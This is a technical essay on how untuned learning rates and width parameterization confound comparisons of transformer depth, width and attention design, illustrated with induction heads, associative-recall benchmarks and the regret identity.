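# Training-procedure confounds in comparisons of transformer depth, width and attention design

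## Depth, width and attention comparisons as tests of a circuit explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a neural network performs by examining its weights and internal activity. They often describe what they find as a circuit, a set of model components and connections that together carry out a specific computation. One way to test such an explanation is to change the architecture. If a behaviour depends on a circuit that needs two attention layers in sequence, a model with only one attention layer should lack the behaviour. In this kind of experiment, called an architecture ablation, researchers train models that differ in one architectural feature, such as the number of layers, the width or the attention design, and check whether the behaviour or the circuit depends on that feature.

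A trained model's score also depends on how the researcher chose to train it, and a choice that suits a two-layer model can suit a one-layer model badly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) state that the ultimate motive for reverse-engineering neural networks is to gain confidence in their safety. If a comparison ties an unwanted behaviour to a circuit but really measured the effect of a badly chosen training setting, an auditor who looks for that circuit and doesn't find it will be falsely reassured.

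### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs at each position a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation in terms that suit the study of circuits. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The residual stream at each position is the sum of the embedding and the output of all layers so far. Each layer's output reaches later layers only through this stream. At the end, a matrix converts each position's vector into logits, one number per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

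A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and their job is to move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head adds a weighted sum of values to the stream. Leaving out a scaling constant:

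$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys determine which position information comes from, while the value matrix and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information moves and how it affects the destination. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable operations. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. Researchers often leave it out of small models built for interpretability research, and these models are called "attention-only".

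Depth is the number of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues compare these dimensions to memory or bandwidth, because a single head often uses only 64 or 128 of them and different heads can write to different parts of the stream without interfering.

Training starts from random weights. An optimizer adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next. The learning rate sets the size of those steps. If it is too small, the training run ends before the model has learned much, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss stops falling or rises sharply. The learning rate, the number of training steps and the number of examples in each step are hyperparameters,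 which are settings the experimenter picks in advance.

### The induction circuit

The circuit that comes up most often in comparisons of depth is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In the sequence A B C A, for example, B followed the first A, so a model that continues the pattern should predict B next. Elhage and colleagues found a circuit in two-layer attention-only models that does this with a pair of heads.

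The head in the first layer is a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at position 2 now holds both the current token, B, and the token before it, A. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, A. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 represents "preceded by A". This key matches the query, so nearly all the attention goes to position 2, and the head's output raises the logit of B, the token there. Elhage and colleagues call this use of an earlier head's output in a later head's keys K-composition. The procedure uses no stored statistics about which words tend to follow which, and it works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

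An induction head ordinarily requires two layers because, as Olsson and colleagues explain, it has to attend according to the token *before* the one it attends to, and a lone head cannot do so. For example, a first-layer head's attention score from position 4 to position 2 can depend on the tokens at those two positions, A and B, and on the positions themselves. It cannot depend on the token at position 1, because no earlier head has carried that information to position 2. The keys need to contain this information, and a two-layer circuit is the usual way to provide it. Olsson and colleagues altered the keys themselves in some of their models, and Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, based on arithmetic with positions, for models that keep position information in the residual stream.

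A one-layer model can still predict some repeated text. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus a collection of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if *keep* occurred earlier and the current token is *in*, make *mind* more likely". In the one-layer model they analysed, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads, which raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared, in places where those tokens are plausible anyway. Some come close to induction. For example, when a name that is usually one token, "Ralph", is split into "R" and "alph", a copying head can attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph". A one-layer model will therefore get a fair number of repetitions right without any induction head, so its difference from a two-layer model is one of degree.

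To find induction heads inside a model, researchers use the prefix-matching score. The idea is to take a sequence $x$ of random tokens, show it to the model twice in a row, and measure how much attention a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after its first occurrence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ as

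$$\mathrm{PS}(h,l) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\ x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the sequence, normally 50. With a sequence of four tokens, the fifth token repeats the first, and the formula picks out the attention from position 5 to position 2. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far scores about 0.014 when $|x|$ is 50, so the two are easy to tell apart.

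Olsson and colleagues require an induction head both to match prefixes and to copy, that is, to raise the logit of the token it attends to, so a high prefix-matching score is not enough. Their models of more than 16 layers had a few heads with good prefix-matching scores that lowered that logit. Aoyama and colleagues also distinguish the score from accuracy on repeated tokens, because the score describes a single head and the accuracy describes the whole model. A test of a circuit explanation needs both kinds of measurement.

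### Three things that "depth matters" can mean

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains a one-layer and a two-layer model with the same width, data, learning rate and number of steps. She then tests them on passages where a pair of tokens has already appeared and its first token has just appeared again. The two-layer model predicts the second token correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the one-layer model 45 per cent. She concludes that depth matters for induction, which could mean at least three different things.

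One is the expressivity claim that no setting of the one-layer model's weights would do the job, however the model was trained. Such a claim needs a proof, which in turn needs an exact task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the input, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, accordingly uses more than one layer for its induction heads. "No weights exist" is therefore shorthand for "no weights exist in a model of this size, for inputs of this length". Because the theorem concerns solving the task on every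 input, it does not by itself show that the invented score of 45 per cent on ordinary passages is the ceiling.

The claim might instead be about learnability, meaning that good one-layer weights exist but training fails to find them. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) argues that research on what transformers can express often overlooks how they would learn it from data, and whether the data are enough to identify the intended function. Expressibility and learnability do differ in at least some cases. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) studies the majority function, which tests whether most bits in a string are ones. A transformer with ideal weights can compute simple functions of this sort, but in the simplified transformer that the proof covers, the error stays large even after a polynomial number of gradient computations.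 *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about PARITY, which tests whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any single bit of any string changes the answer to PARITY. Given long enough inputs, however, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes its output, and the paper derives from this that PARITY is unlearnable at sufficient length. Neither result is about induction, and I would not use them to draw conclusions about it, but they do show that a model's failure to learn a function does not imply that it could not have represented it.

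Sanford and colleagues recount that Bietti and colleagues (2023) had found one-layer transformers difficult to train on the induction task, under one particular way of generating the data, while two-layer transformers trained successfully. Failed training runs alone can't show whether adequate weights don't exist or the optimizer couldn't find them. The size theorem resolved this ambiguity for small models.

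A claim about learnability, that training does not find the weights, also depends on the optimizer, learning rate, dataset and number of training steps, and it grows stronger as the researcher tries more of these. In the invented example she tried one combination. If another learning rate would have taken the one-layer model to 63 per cent, and the two-layer model was already at its best, then 18 of the 25 points between them came from the choice of learning rate.

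Interpretability researchers usually want to establish mediation, meaning that the two-layer model does better *because* it contains the induction circuit. An expressivity proof that one layer could never do the task does not establish this, because the two-layer model might do better for some other reason. For example, a second layer brings more heads, and Elhage and colleagues point out that without composition between layers these would simply supply more skip-trigrams. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, every layer had 12 heads, so the two-layer model had 24 heads to the one-layer model's 12, as well as more parameters.

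Olsson and colleagues call the contrast with one-layer models "pretty weak evidence by itself", since such models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. They also raise the possibility that models acquire a general ability during training to compose layers through the residual stream, which makes induction heads and several other mechanisms possible. Induction heads would then accompany the improvement across models without causing most of it.

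To test whether induction heads explain the two-layer model's lead over the one-layer model, the researcher has to intervene inside the two-layer model, for instance by deleting those heads after training and testing it again, as Olsson and colleagues did with their small models. If accuracy falls from 70 to 46 per cent, the heads plausibly account for nearly all of the lead. If it falls only to 66 per cent, most of the lead has another source. The two models' original scores are compatible with either result. They also don't show whether the one-layer model had better weights that training failed to find.

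### Training-procedure confounds

The invented comparison used one learning rate for both models. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for people who train neural networks, uses almost this comparison as an example and recommends against a shared learning rate, even though changing only one thing looks like good experimental practice. When the question is whether more hidden layers lower the error, the guide calls the learning rate a "nuisance" hyperparameter. A fair comparison needs a separate search for the best learning rate at each depth, because the best value generally depends on the architecture. The guide adds that if the experimenter holds any setting fixed, the conclusion might not hold at other values of that setting.

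A training-procedure confound is a training choice that affects the architectures under comparison differently and so contributes to the measured difference between them. Architecture can affect the score in three ways. The first is through the circuit, because the second layer makes an induction head possible and the induction head raises the score. The second is through the model's other capacities, such as extra heads, extra parameters and mechanisms that nobody has named. The third, where the confound arises, is through how well the shared training settings suit each architecture. The experiment measures the combined effect of all three, while the circuit explanation concerns only the first.

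In the strict statistical sense, a confounder here would be a common cause of the architecture and the score. There is none, because the experimenter assigns the architecture. The training settings are identical in both runs, but their effect differs between architectures, much as one dose of a drug may be right for an adult and wrong for a child. Averaging over more runs does not remove this error, because every run at the same ill-suited setting has it.

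The diagram can also be used to predict the effects of width and attention design. The induction circuit needs space in the residual stream for the identities of both the previous and current tokens, so a very narrow model might lack the circuit. Changing how a head forms its keys might give a one-layer model the information it lacks, or remove that information from a deeper model. Changing either the width or the keys can also affect the model's other capacities and its best training settings.

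The diagram also needs an arrow from the fit of the training settings to the circuit itself. Suppose that a two-layer and a four-layer model can both hold an induction circuit, but the shared learning rate is far too high for the deeper one. Its induction heads never form, its prefix-matching scores stay near 0.014, and its accuracy on repeated tokens is poor. Because the circuit and the behaviour are both missing, this looks like good support for the circuit explanation, which may well be right about what induction heads do. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that four layers prevent the heads from forming. Inspecting the model shows that the circuit is absent, but she would have to train it again at a better learning rate to find out whether the architecture was the reason.

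## How an untuned learning rate creates or hides an architecture difference

Keeping the learning rate, data, optimizer and number of steps constant is not enough to attribute a difference in score between two architectures to the architecture itself. Researchers often make this inference on the grounds that only the architecture changed. The flaw is easy to miss because both the premise and the conclusion can be true on some reading.

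The same learning rate can have very different effects on two models. Suppose each model has a single weight $w$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta h w$ from the weight, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. Suppose model A has $h=1$, model B has $h=8$, and both start at $w=1$. With a learning rate of 0.3, each step multiplies A's weight by 0.7, which brings it to 0.03 after ten steps. B's weight is multiplied by −1.4, so it overshoots zero by more each time and is 29 away after ten steps. With a learning rate of one eighth, B reaches zero in one step, while A is still at 0.26 after ten. Both models have a lowest possible loss of zero, so which one looks better depends only on the learning rate. Real networks have many weights, and the usual optimizers rescale the gradient before each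 step, but there is still a largest step size at which training remains stable, and it differs between architectures.

When two architectures are trained at the same learning rate, with everything else also held fixed, the architecture causes any difference in score, apart from random variation between runs. But this is the effect of the architecture at one learning rate, and researchers usually want to conclude something broader, such as that one architecture is better at the task or that the other lacks the mechanism for it. Such a conclusion assumes that the chosen rate suits both architectures about equally well. Keeping the rate constant provides no evidence for this assumption, and if the rate came from earlier work on one of the two architectures, there is a specific reason to doubt it.

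### The regret identity

The size of the error has a simple formula. Write $L_A(\eta)$ for the loss of architecture A after training at learning rate $\eta$, and $L_A^*$ for its lowest loss over all learning rates. The tuning regret of A is the loss it incurs because the rate is not its best one:

$$R_A(\eta) = L_A(\eta) - L_A^*$$

Regret is zero at A's best rate and can never be negative. Since $L_A(\eta) = L_A^* + R_A(\eta)$, and the same holds for B, subtracting one from the other gives

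$$\underbrace{L_A(\eta) - L_B(\eta)}_{\text{fixed-setting difference}} = \underbrace{L_A^* - L_B^*}_{\text{tuned difference}} + \underbrace{R_A(\eta) - R_B(\eta)}_{\text{difference in regret}}$$

A fixed-setting comparison trains every architecture with the same hyperparameter values and measures the left-hand side, while a tuned comparison trains each architecture at its own best settings and measures the first term on the right. The identity holds regardless of how loss depends on the learning rate, and $\eta$ can also stand for several hyperparameters at once.

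To see how large the error can be, assume that regret is 0.02 nats times the squared number of doublings between the rate used and the best rate. A nat is the usual unit of language-model loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose that B is truly better than A by 0.03 nats, but its best learning rate is four times lower than A's. A researcher who trains both at A's best rate gives A no regret. B is two doublings away from its own best rate, so its regret is $0.02 \times 2^2 = 0.08$ nats. The measured difference is $0.03 + (0 - 0.08) = -0.05$, and B appears 0.05 nats worse. The same two architectures give different results at other shared rates:

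| Shared learning rate | Regret of A (nats) | Regret of B (nats) | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice A's best | 0.02 | 0.18 | B worse by 0.13 |
| A's best | 0 | 0.08 | B worse by 0.05 |
| Half of A's best | 0.02 | 0.02 | B better by 0.03 |
| A quarter of A's best (B's best) | 0.08 | 0 | B better by 0.11 |

At half of A's best learning rate, neither model is at its best, but the comparison is still correct because their regrets cancel. At about 0.65 times A's best rate, the two models tie, so someone who ran only that experiment might wrongly report that the architecture makes no difference.

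Tuning the learning rate for a new architecture while leaving the baseline at a default always biases the comparison towards the new architecture, because only the baseline falls short of its best performance. Tuning only the losing architecture is more informative. If it still loses at its best learning rate, tuning the winner as well could only widen the gap.

### What tuning changed on associative recall

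The best-known case involves multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads a sequence of key-value pairs, such as A 6 I 9 C 7, followed by several of the keys, and must return the value paired with each one. The pairings are random and change with every example, so the model can't memorize them. The induction circuit performs a similar task.

Researchers use MQAR to compare attention, which can look back at every earlier token, with recurrent models, which read a sequence one token at a time and must recover the answer from a fixed-size summary called the state. Many modern recurrent designs are state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Zoology*, from theory and experiments, that the newer recurrent models solve MQAR only if their width roughly equals the sequence length.

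Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that the learning rate caused part of this result. Their six main models were standard attention, another attention-based design called Based, and four recurrent designs (Mamba, Hyena, H3 and RWKV). They tested each model with one and two layers and at six widths from 64 to 2,048. The sequences ranged from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs, and every model trained on 100,000 examples for 50 passes. For each combination of model, width and sequence length, they searched a finer grid of learning rates than Arora and colleagues had, used three random seeds, and reported the accuracy at the best rate. The study, including parallel experiments on copying text, took more than 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 GPU hours.

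Attention did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and rose abruptly to near their best accuracy within a narrow window, which the grid of Arora and colleagues could miss. If the successful rates span a factor of two, for example, and neighbouring grid points are a factor of ten apart, the grid has only about a 30 per cent chance of containing a successful rate. An experimenter who misses the window sees failure at every rate tried, just as if the architecture could not do the task.

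The finer grid improved the recurrent models, Mamba most of all. When Okpekpe and Orvieto reran the original code with the original grid, Mamba struggled on long sequences. With the finer grid, two-layer Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width. One layer was enough in some settings. For example, a one-layer Mamba of width 64 solved sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. The rule that width must roughly match sequence length therefore does not hold for Mamba. Arora and colleagues had not included Mamba in their published experiments, and the earlier Mamba results came from a blog post with somewhat different settings, so the correction applies more directly to the general rule than to a published Mamba score.

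Several of the earlier differences remained after the search. Hyena still performed much worse than attention at small widths. In the one-layer experiments on 256-token sequences, the smallest Hyena that solved the task had a width of 1,024, so the earlier rule about width still held fairly well for Hyena. Two-layer attention solved every setting under both grids.

One-layer attention failed even at its best learning rate. It recalled about one pair per sequence, however many there were, and increasing its width from 64 to 2,048 made no difference. This is the study's most useful result for the induction circuit, because it compares the same mechanism at two depths with a separate learning-rate search for each. A shared learning rate therefore cannot explain the gap, at least within the range searched. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues also supports a depth difference, though it does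 not settle what a model 2,048 wide can do with 64 tokens. For the widest models, the experiment shows only that training failed at every rate tried. Okpekpe and Orvieto made a single attention layer succeed only by adding a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens.

The paper's central thesis is that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how well they train rather than in what they can express. The Mamba results support this well, but the thesis is too broad for the rest of the data. Even with tuned learning rates, Hyena failed at widths where attention succeeded, and a one-layer attention model failed where a one-layer Mamba succeeded.

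### The identity in measured numbers

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a preprint of preliminary results that has not been peer reviewed, gives the figures needed to calculate each regret. It compares the official version of Mamba-2 with a gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that corrects the value stored under a key when it writes a new one. Boesch and Wee added a short convolution to the DeltaNet because Mamba-2 already has one. Both models had one layer and the same state size, and had to recall 32 pairs. Each was trained at three learning rates, with five seeds per rate.

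With accuracy, higher is better, so regret is the best accuracy minus the accuracy obtained. Both models did best at a learning rate of 0.003, where the DeltaNet led by 0.045. The last column shows how much of its lead at each rate comes from the difference in regret:

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | DeltaNet's lead | Part due to regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 | +0.100 | +0.055 |
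| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 | +0.045 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 | −0.276 | −0.321 |

At the shared default learning rate of 0.001, Mamba-2 had a regret of 0.088 and the DeltaNet 0.033, so more than half of the DeltaNet's lead came from the learning rate. At 0.01, two of Mamba-2's five runs and four of the DeltaNet's collapsed, and the ranking reversed. Both models had the same best rate among the three tested. A shared optimum therefore does not make a comparison at another rate reliable, because one model may lose accuracy faster than the other away from the optimum.

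In the same preprint, a larger gap shrank when Boesch and Wee tuned both versions. At a shared learning rate, adding the short convolution to the gated DeltaNet raised its accuracy from 0.518 to 0.983. With each version at its best rate, the scores were 0.870 and 0.999, so the benefit fell from 0.47 to 0.13. They also compared two ways of updating the state in models that both had the convolution, and the difference was 0.034 at a shared rate and about 0.002 after tuning. The tuned result is weak evidence on whether the two updates are equally good, because both models were by then close to perfect and a harder version of the task might have separated them.

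One gap remained after tuning, in their own implementation of Mamba-2. The version without a convolution never scored above 0.172 at any of three learning rates, while the version with one scored 0.592 at the default rate. Only the losing version was tuned, so the gap of 0.42 should be a lower bound on the tuned gap. I would still be cautious about it, because their implementation trained less well than the official one, and Okpekpe and Orvieto got 98 per cent from a tuned one-layer Mamba with its convolution removed. The tasks and models differ, but the conflict is a reminder that the best rate in any experiment is only the best of those tried.

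### One shared rate, or one for each mechanism

Both designs are still in use. The 2026 paper *Memory by Design* uses one shared setting without per-model tuning for a learned recall task, but selects learning rates by validation accuracy for MQAR.

*Variational Linear Attention* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) proposes VLA, an attention mechanism that stores associations in a fixed-size matrix and steers new writes away from recently used directions. Pandey and Singh compared it with standard softmax attention, linear attention and a form of DeltaNet, all inside the same two-layer transformer of width 128. They trained all four at a learning rate of 0.0003 on the same schedule and report no search over other rates. With 24 pairs to recall, VLA scored 1.000 and standard attention 0.081.

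Standard attention's score is suspiciously low. With only 4 pairs it reached 0.26, about what a model would get by picking one of the four values in the sequence at random. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that two-layer attention solved MQAR with as many as 64 pairs, at half this width and with a far larger vocabulary. If the two versions of the task are comparable, standard attention could have scored near-perfectly, and most of VLA's lead over it came from the training settings. The learning rate may not be the cause. Pandey and Singh trained for 2,000 or 3,000 steps (the paper gives both figures) on batches of 64, or at most 192,000 sequences, while each model in the other study processed five million, counting repeats. Standard attention may have needed a better learning rate, more steps or both.

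Pandey and Singh conclude that the differences on MQAR come from the attention mechanism and not from unstable training, because all four models learned a simple copying task by about step 150 with almost identical loss curves. Success at copying suggests that the implementations work, but it is much weaker evidence that the learning rates were well tuned. A rate that suits one task may not suit another, and a rate that is too low can make the loss fall smoothly but too slowly, without any instability. The DeltaNet results are also hard to interpret, because accuracy with 8 pairs ranges from about 0.01 to 0.97 across the paper's experiments, which differ in sequence length and other details. VLA's high scores still show that it can do the task within its capacity, but the design does not support the claim that the other mechanisms can't.

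In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach. They placed five attention mechanisms in a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, and tested how well each coped with artificial fog in the pictures. They tuned every mechanism separately on each of three image datasets. The starting learning rates they settled on run from 0.00005 to 0.001, a twentyfold range. On the Imagenette dataset, softmax attention used 0.001 and sigmoid attention 0.00005, so a single shared rate would probably have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. (The paper also describes a schedule that lowers the rate to a minimum of 0.001, which is higher than most of these starting values, so the rates actually used are not entirely clear.)

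Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tuned each attention mechanism separately, which created other problems because they tuned much more than the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the feed-forward hidden width was 384 for softmax attention and 1,536 for sigmoid attention. Batch size, the number of heads and the number of training epochs also varied. The comparison is therefore between the best complete model found for each mechanism, and it can't isolate the effect of the mechanism. They also used only one random seed per configuration.

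They tuned on clean images only. In their most dramatic result, linear attention scored 89.1 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images but 1.0 per cent after training on foggy ones, and they advise against using it in noisy conditions. Settings that gave linear attention little regret on clean images may have given it much more on foggy ones, but they did not test this. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent, so the foggy run may also have broken down numerically. Retuning on foggy images would show whether linear attention fails there or only fails at these settings.

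### Is robustness to the learning rate an architectural property?

A defender of the fixed-setting comparison can object that the regret term is a property of the architecture. With the same optimizer and data, Mamba's window of good learning rates was narrow and attention's was wide. Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that Mamba-2 was slightly more stable than Mamba, and that DeltaNet was about as robust to the choice of learning rate as a transformer. They suspect that the decay in Mamba's state makes gradients from distant tokens vanish, and that DeltaNet avoids this. People who train large models can try only a few learning rates, so an architecture that works at almost any of them has a real advantage, and on this view subtracting the regret leaves that advantage out of the comparison.

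I think the objection is right about robustness, but "this architecture is hard to train" is a different claim from "this architecture cannot do the task". A single successful run at any learning rate refutes the second claim, as the tuned Mamba runs did for long sequences, but not the first. Nor can a test at one shared rate establish that an architecture is fragile, because failure there could mean that only a narrow range of rates works, that a wide range works elsewhere, or that no rate works. To show fragility, a researcher has to train at many rates and report how much of the range works.

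If one-layer models fail because they lack an earlier head, as a circuit explanation would claim, a better learning rate should not help them. A comparison at one fixed learning rate cannot test this, because the one-layer models score low whether or not a better rate would help.

Robustness to the learning rate also depends on more than the architecture. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that mix attention layers with state-space layers. They ran their own learning-rate sweep on associative recall because earlier work had reported that Mamba was sensitive to the learning rate. To their surprise, the pure state-space models were remarkably resilient to it, but some hybrids made mostly of state-space layers had a very narrow band of good rates. The sweep also showed that the ranking of the architectures stayed mostly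 the same between 0.0001 and 0.001, so a shared rate in that range would have given roughly the right order.

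## Comparing widths under standard and maximal-update scaling

A researcher who suspects that a circuit needs a wide residual stream might train the same transformer at widths 256 and 1,024 and check whether the circuit appears in both. If both models train at a learning rate of 0.001, they differ in more than width, because each training step has a larger effect on the wider model. A short calculation gives the direction and rough size of this mismatch, whereas finding learning rates that worked for the recurrent models on MQAR required a search.

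### Why the same learning rate has a different effect at each width

Most researchers train transformers with the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so each step moves the weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's scale.

A neuron in a hidden layer with $n$ inputs computes $h = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each input $x_i$ has a size of about 1. The usual initialization draws the weights at random with variance $1/n$, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term. At the start of training, $h$ is therefore about $\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$ at every width.

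The changes that training makes do not cancel in this way. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is $g x_i$, where $g$ is the same for all the weights of the neuron. On the first step, Adam moves each weight by $\eta$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. If the model then sees the same input again, $h$ has changed by

$$\Delta h = \sum_i \Delta w_i\, x_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \sum_i |x_i| \approx -\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\eta n$$

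Every term has the same sign, so the $n$ small changes add up to about $\eta n$. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step shifts $h$, which started at about 1, by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 1.02 at width 1,024. To match the narrow model's shift, the wide model needs a learning rate of 0.00025, and in general $\eta$ has to be proportional to $1/n$. If both models use 0.00025, their shifts still differ, because the narrow model then shifts by only 0.06 per step.

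The calculation assumes that later inputs resemble the ones that produced the update. If they were unrelated, the changes would partly cancel, and the shift would grow with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. A later dispute centres on how far real training departs from this assumption.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest or made its training diverge. These networks used plain gradient descent, whose exact scaling differs from Adam's, but the best rate also shifted in transformers trained with Adam. In another experiment, they varied only the width. At a small fixed learning rate, wider models learned better until the pattern broke down at width 2,048. At a large fixed rate, wider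 models could do strictly worse, so someone who tested only that rate would conclude that width is harmful.

### Different rules for different weights

Dividing the single learning rate by the width does not solve the problem, because the calculation above does not apply to the embedding. The model looks up a token's embedding directly, without summing over the width, so each of its $n$ numbers moves by $\eta$ per step whatever the model's width. Cutting the rate to a quarter to suit the hidden layers therefore makes the embeddings learn four times more slowly.

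The usual scheme, which Yang and colleagues call the standard parameterization (SP), sets the initial variance by the number of inputs and uses one learning rate for all weights, whatever the width. Their alternative, the maximal-update parameterization (µP), scales each group of weights separately so that an update has about the same effect at every width. The rules for Adam are below, with $n$ for the width and $d$ for the number of dimensions in each head's queries and keys:

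| Quantity | SP | µP | µP change from width 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding: initial variance | constant | constant | none |
| Embedding: learning rate | constant | constant | none |
| Hidden weights: initial variance | $\propto 1/n$ | $\propto 1/n$ | divide by 4 |
| Hidden weights: learning rate | constant | $\propto 1/n$ | divide by 4 |
| Output weights: initial variance | $\propto 1/n$ | $\propto 1/n^2$ | divide by 16 |
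| Output weights: learning rate | constant | $\propto 1/n$ | divide by 4 |
| Attention score | $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ | $q \cdot k/d$ | divide by 4 if $d$ also grows fourfold |

(One line in the paper's appendix gives the embedding a learning rate proportional to $n$ under Adam. This looks like a slip, because the paper's tables and its walkthrough for transformers both keep the rate constant.)

Each logit is a sum over all $n$ dimensions of the final residual stream, so the learning rate of the output weights has to shrink for the same reason as in the hidden layers. The attention score is a sum over the $d$ dimensions of a query and a key. At initialization the query and key are nearly uncorrelated, so their dot product grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the score steady. Training makes them correlated, and the dot product then grows with $d$. If the head size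 rises from 64 to 256, the score for a strongly aligned query and key doubles under the usual division but stays the same under division by $d$. The choice of divisor doesn't affect width scaling if the researcher widens the model by adding heads of a fixed size.

Tuning a single learning rate can't fully fix SP. In a wide SP model, the best single rate is a compromise between layers that need a small rate and embeddings that need a larger one. Yang and colleagues found that a µP transformer of width 8,192 beat an SP transformer of the same width even after they tuned the SP model's learning rate. A comparison of widths can therefore still understate the wider model's performance if researchers tune only one rate for the whole network.

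µP lets an experimenter find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Yang and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation by tuning a model at a quarter of the target width. When they copied the settings to the full-width model under SP, training diverged. Under µP, the median score across 25 repetitions of the whole search was 35.33 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 35.00 when they spent the same compute on tuning the full model directly.

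Their largest test is less well controlled. They tuned a model with about 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a re-run with GPT-3's original settings. They disclose that the re-run mistakenly used absolute attention, while the µP model used relative attention, and that the two runs also differed in numerical precision. The 0.05 gap therefore combines the effects of tuning and attention design.

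For interpretability work, the lower limits on transfer matter more than the upper ones. Yang and colleagues found that settings generally transferred between language models that were at least about 256 wide and trained for at least about 5,000 steps. Very small heads also made the best settings erratic. With only 8 dimensions per head, the best multiplier for the attention scores did not transfer accurately to wider models, and Yang and colleagues recommend at least 32 dimensions per head. Many of the toy models in which researchers look for circuits are narrower than 256, so µP may work less well on them.

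### Width and the learning of an associative memory

The clearest interpretability example of a width effect that partly depends on tuning comes from Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*. They studied how an induction circuit forms in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of characters in which certain trigger characters are always followed by the same output character within one sequence. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory that stores pairs of vectors. If $u_i$ represents an input and $v_j$ the output that belongs with it, the matrix

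$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

returns approximately $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ when it receives $u_i$, provided that the input vectors barely overlap. Random vectors of unit length overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ now stands for the width of the model. The overlap is about 0.13 at width 64 and 0.03 at width 1,024, so a wider model has less interference between the pairs it stores.

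To measure the effect of width, Bietti and colleagues trained only the induction head's output matrix. They tracked recall accuracy, the share of tokens for which the matrix gives the correct output the highest score. Even with a tuned learning rate, wider models learned the memory faster, and a width of 128 was enough to learn it within a few steps. Without tuning, the narrow models fell further behind. They say this extra slowdown is likely due to their use of standard parameterization (SP), but they report no run with maximal-update parameterization (µP) that would test this.

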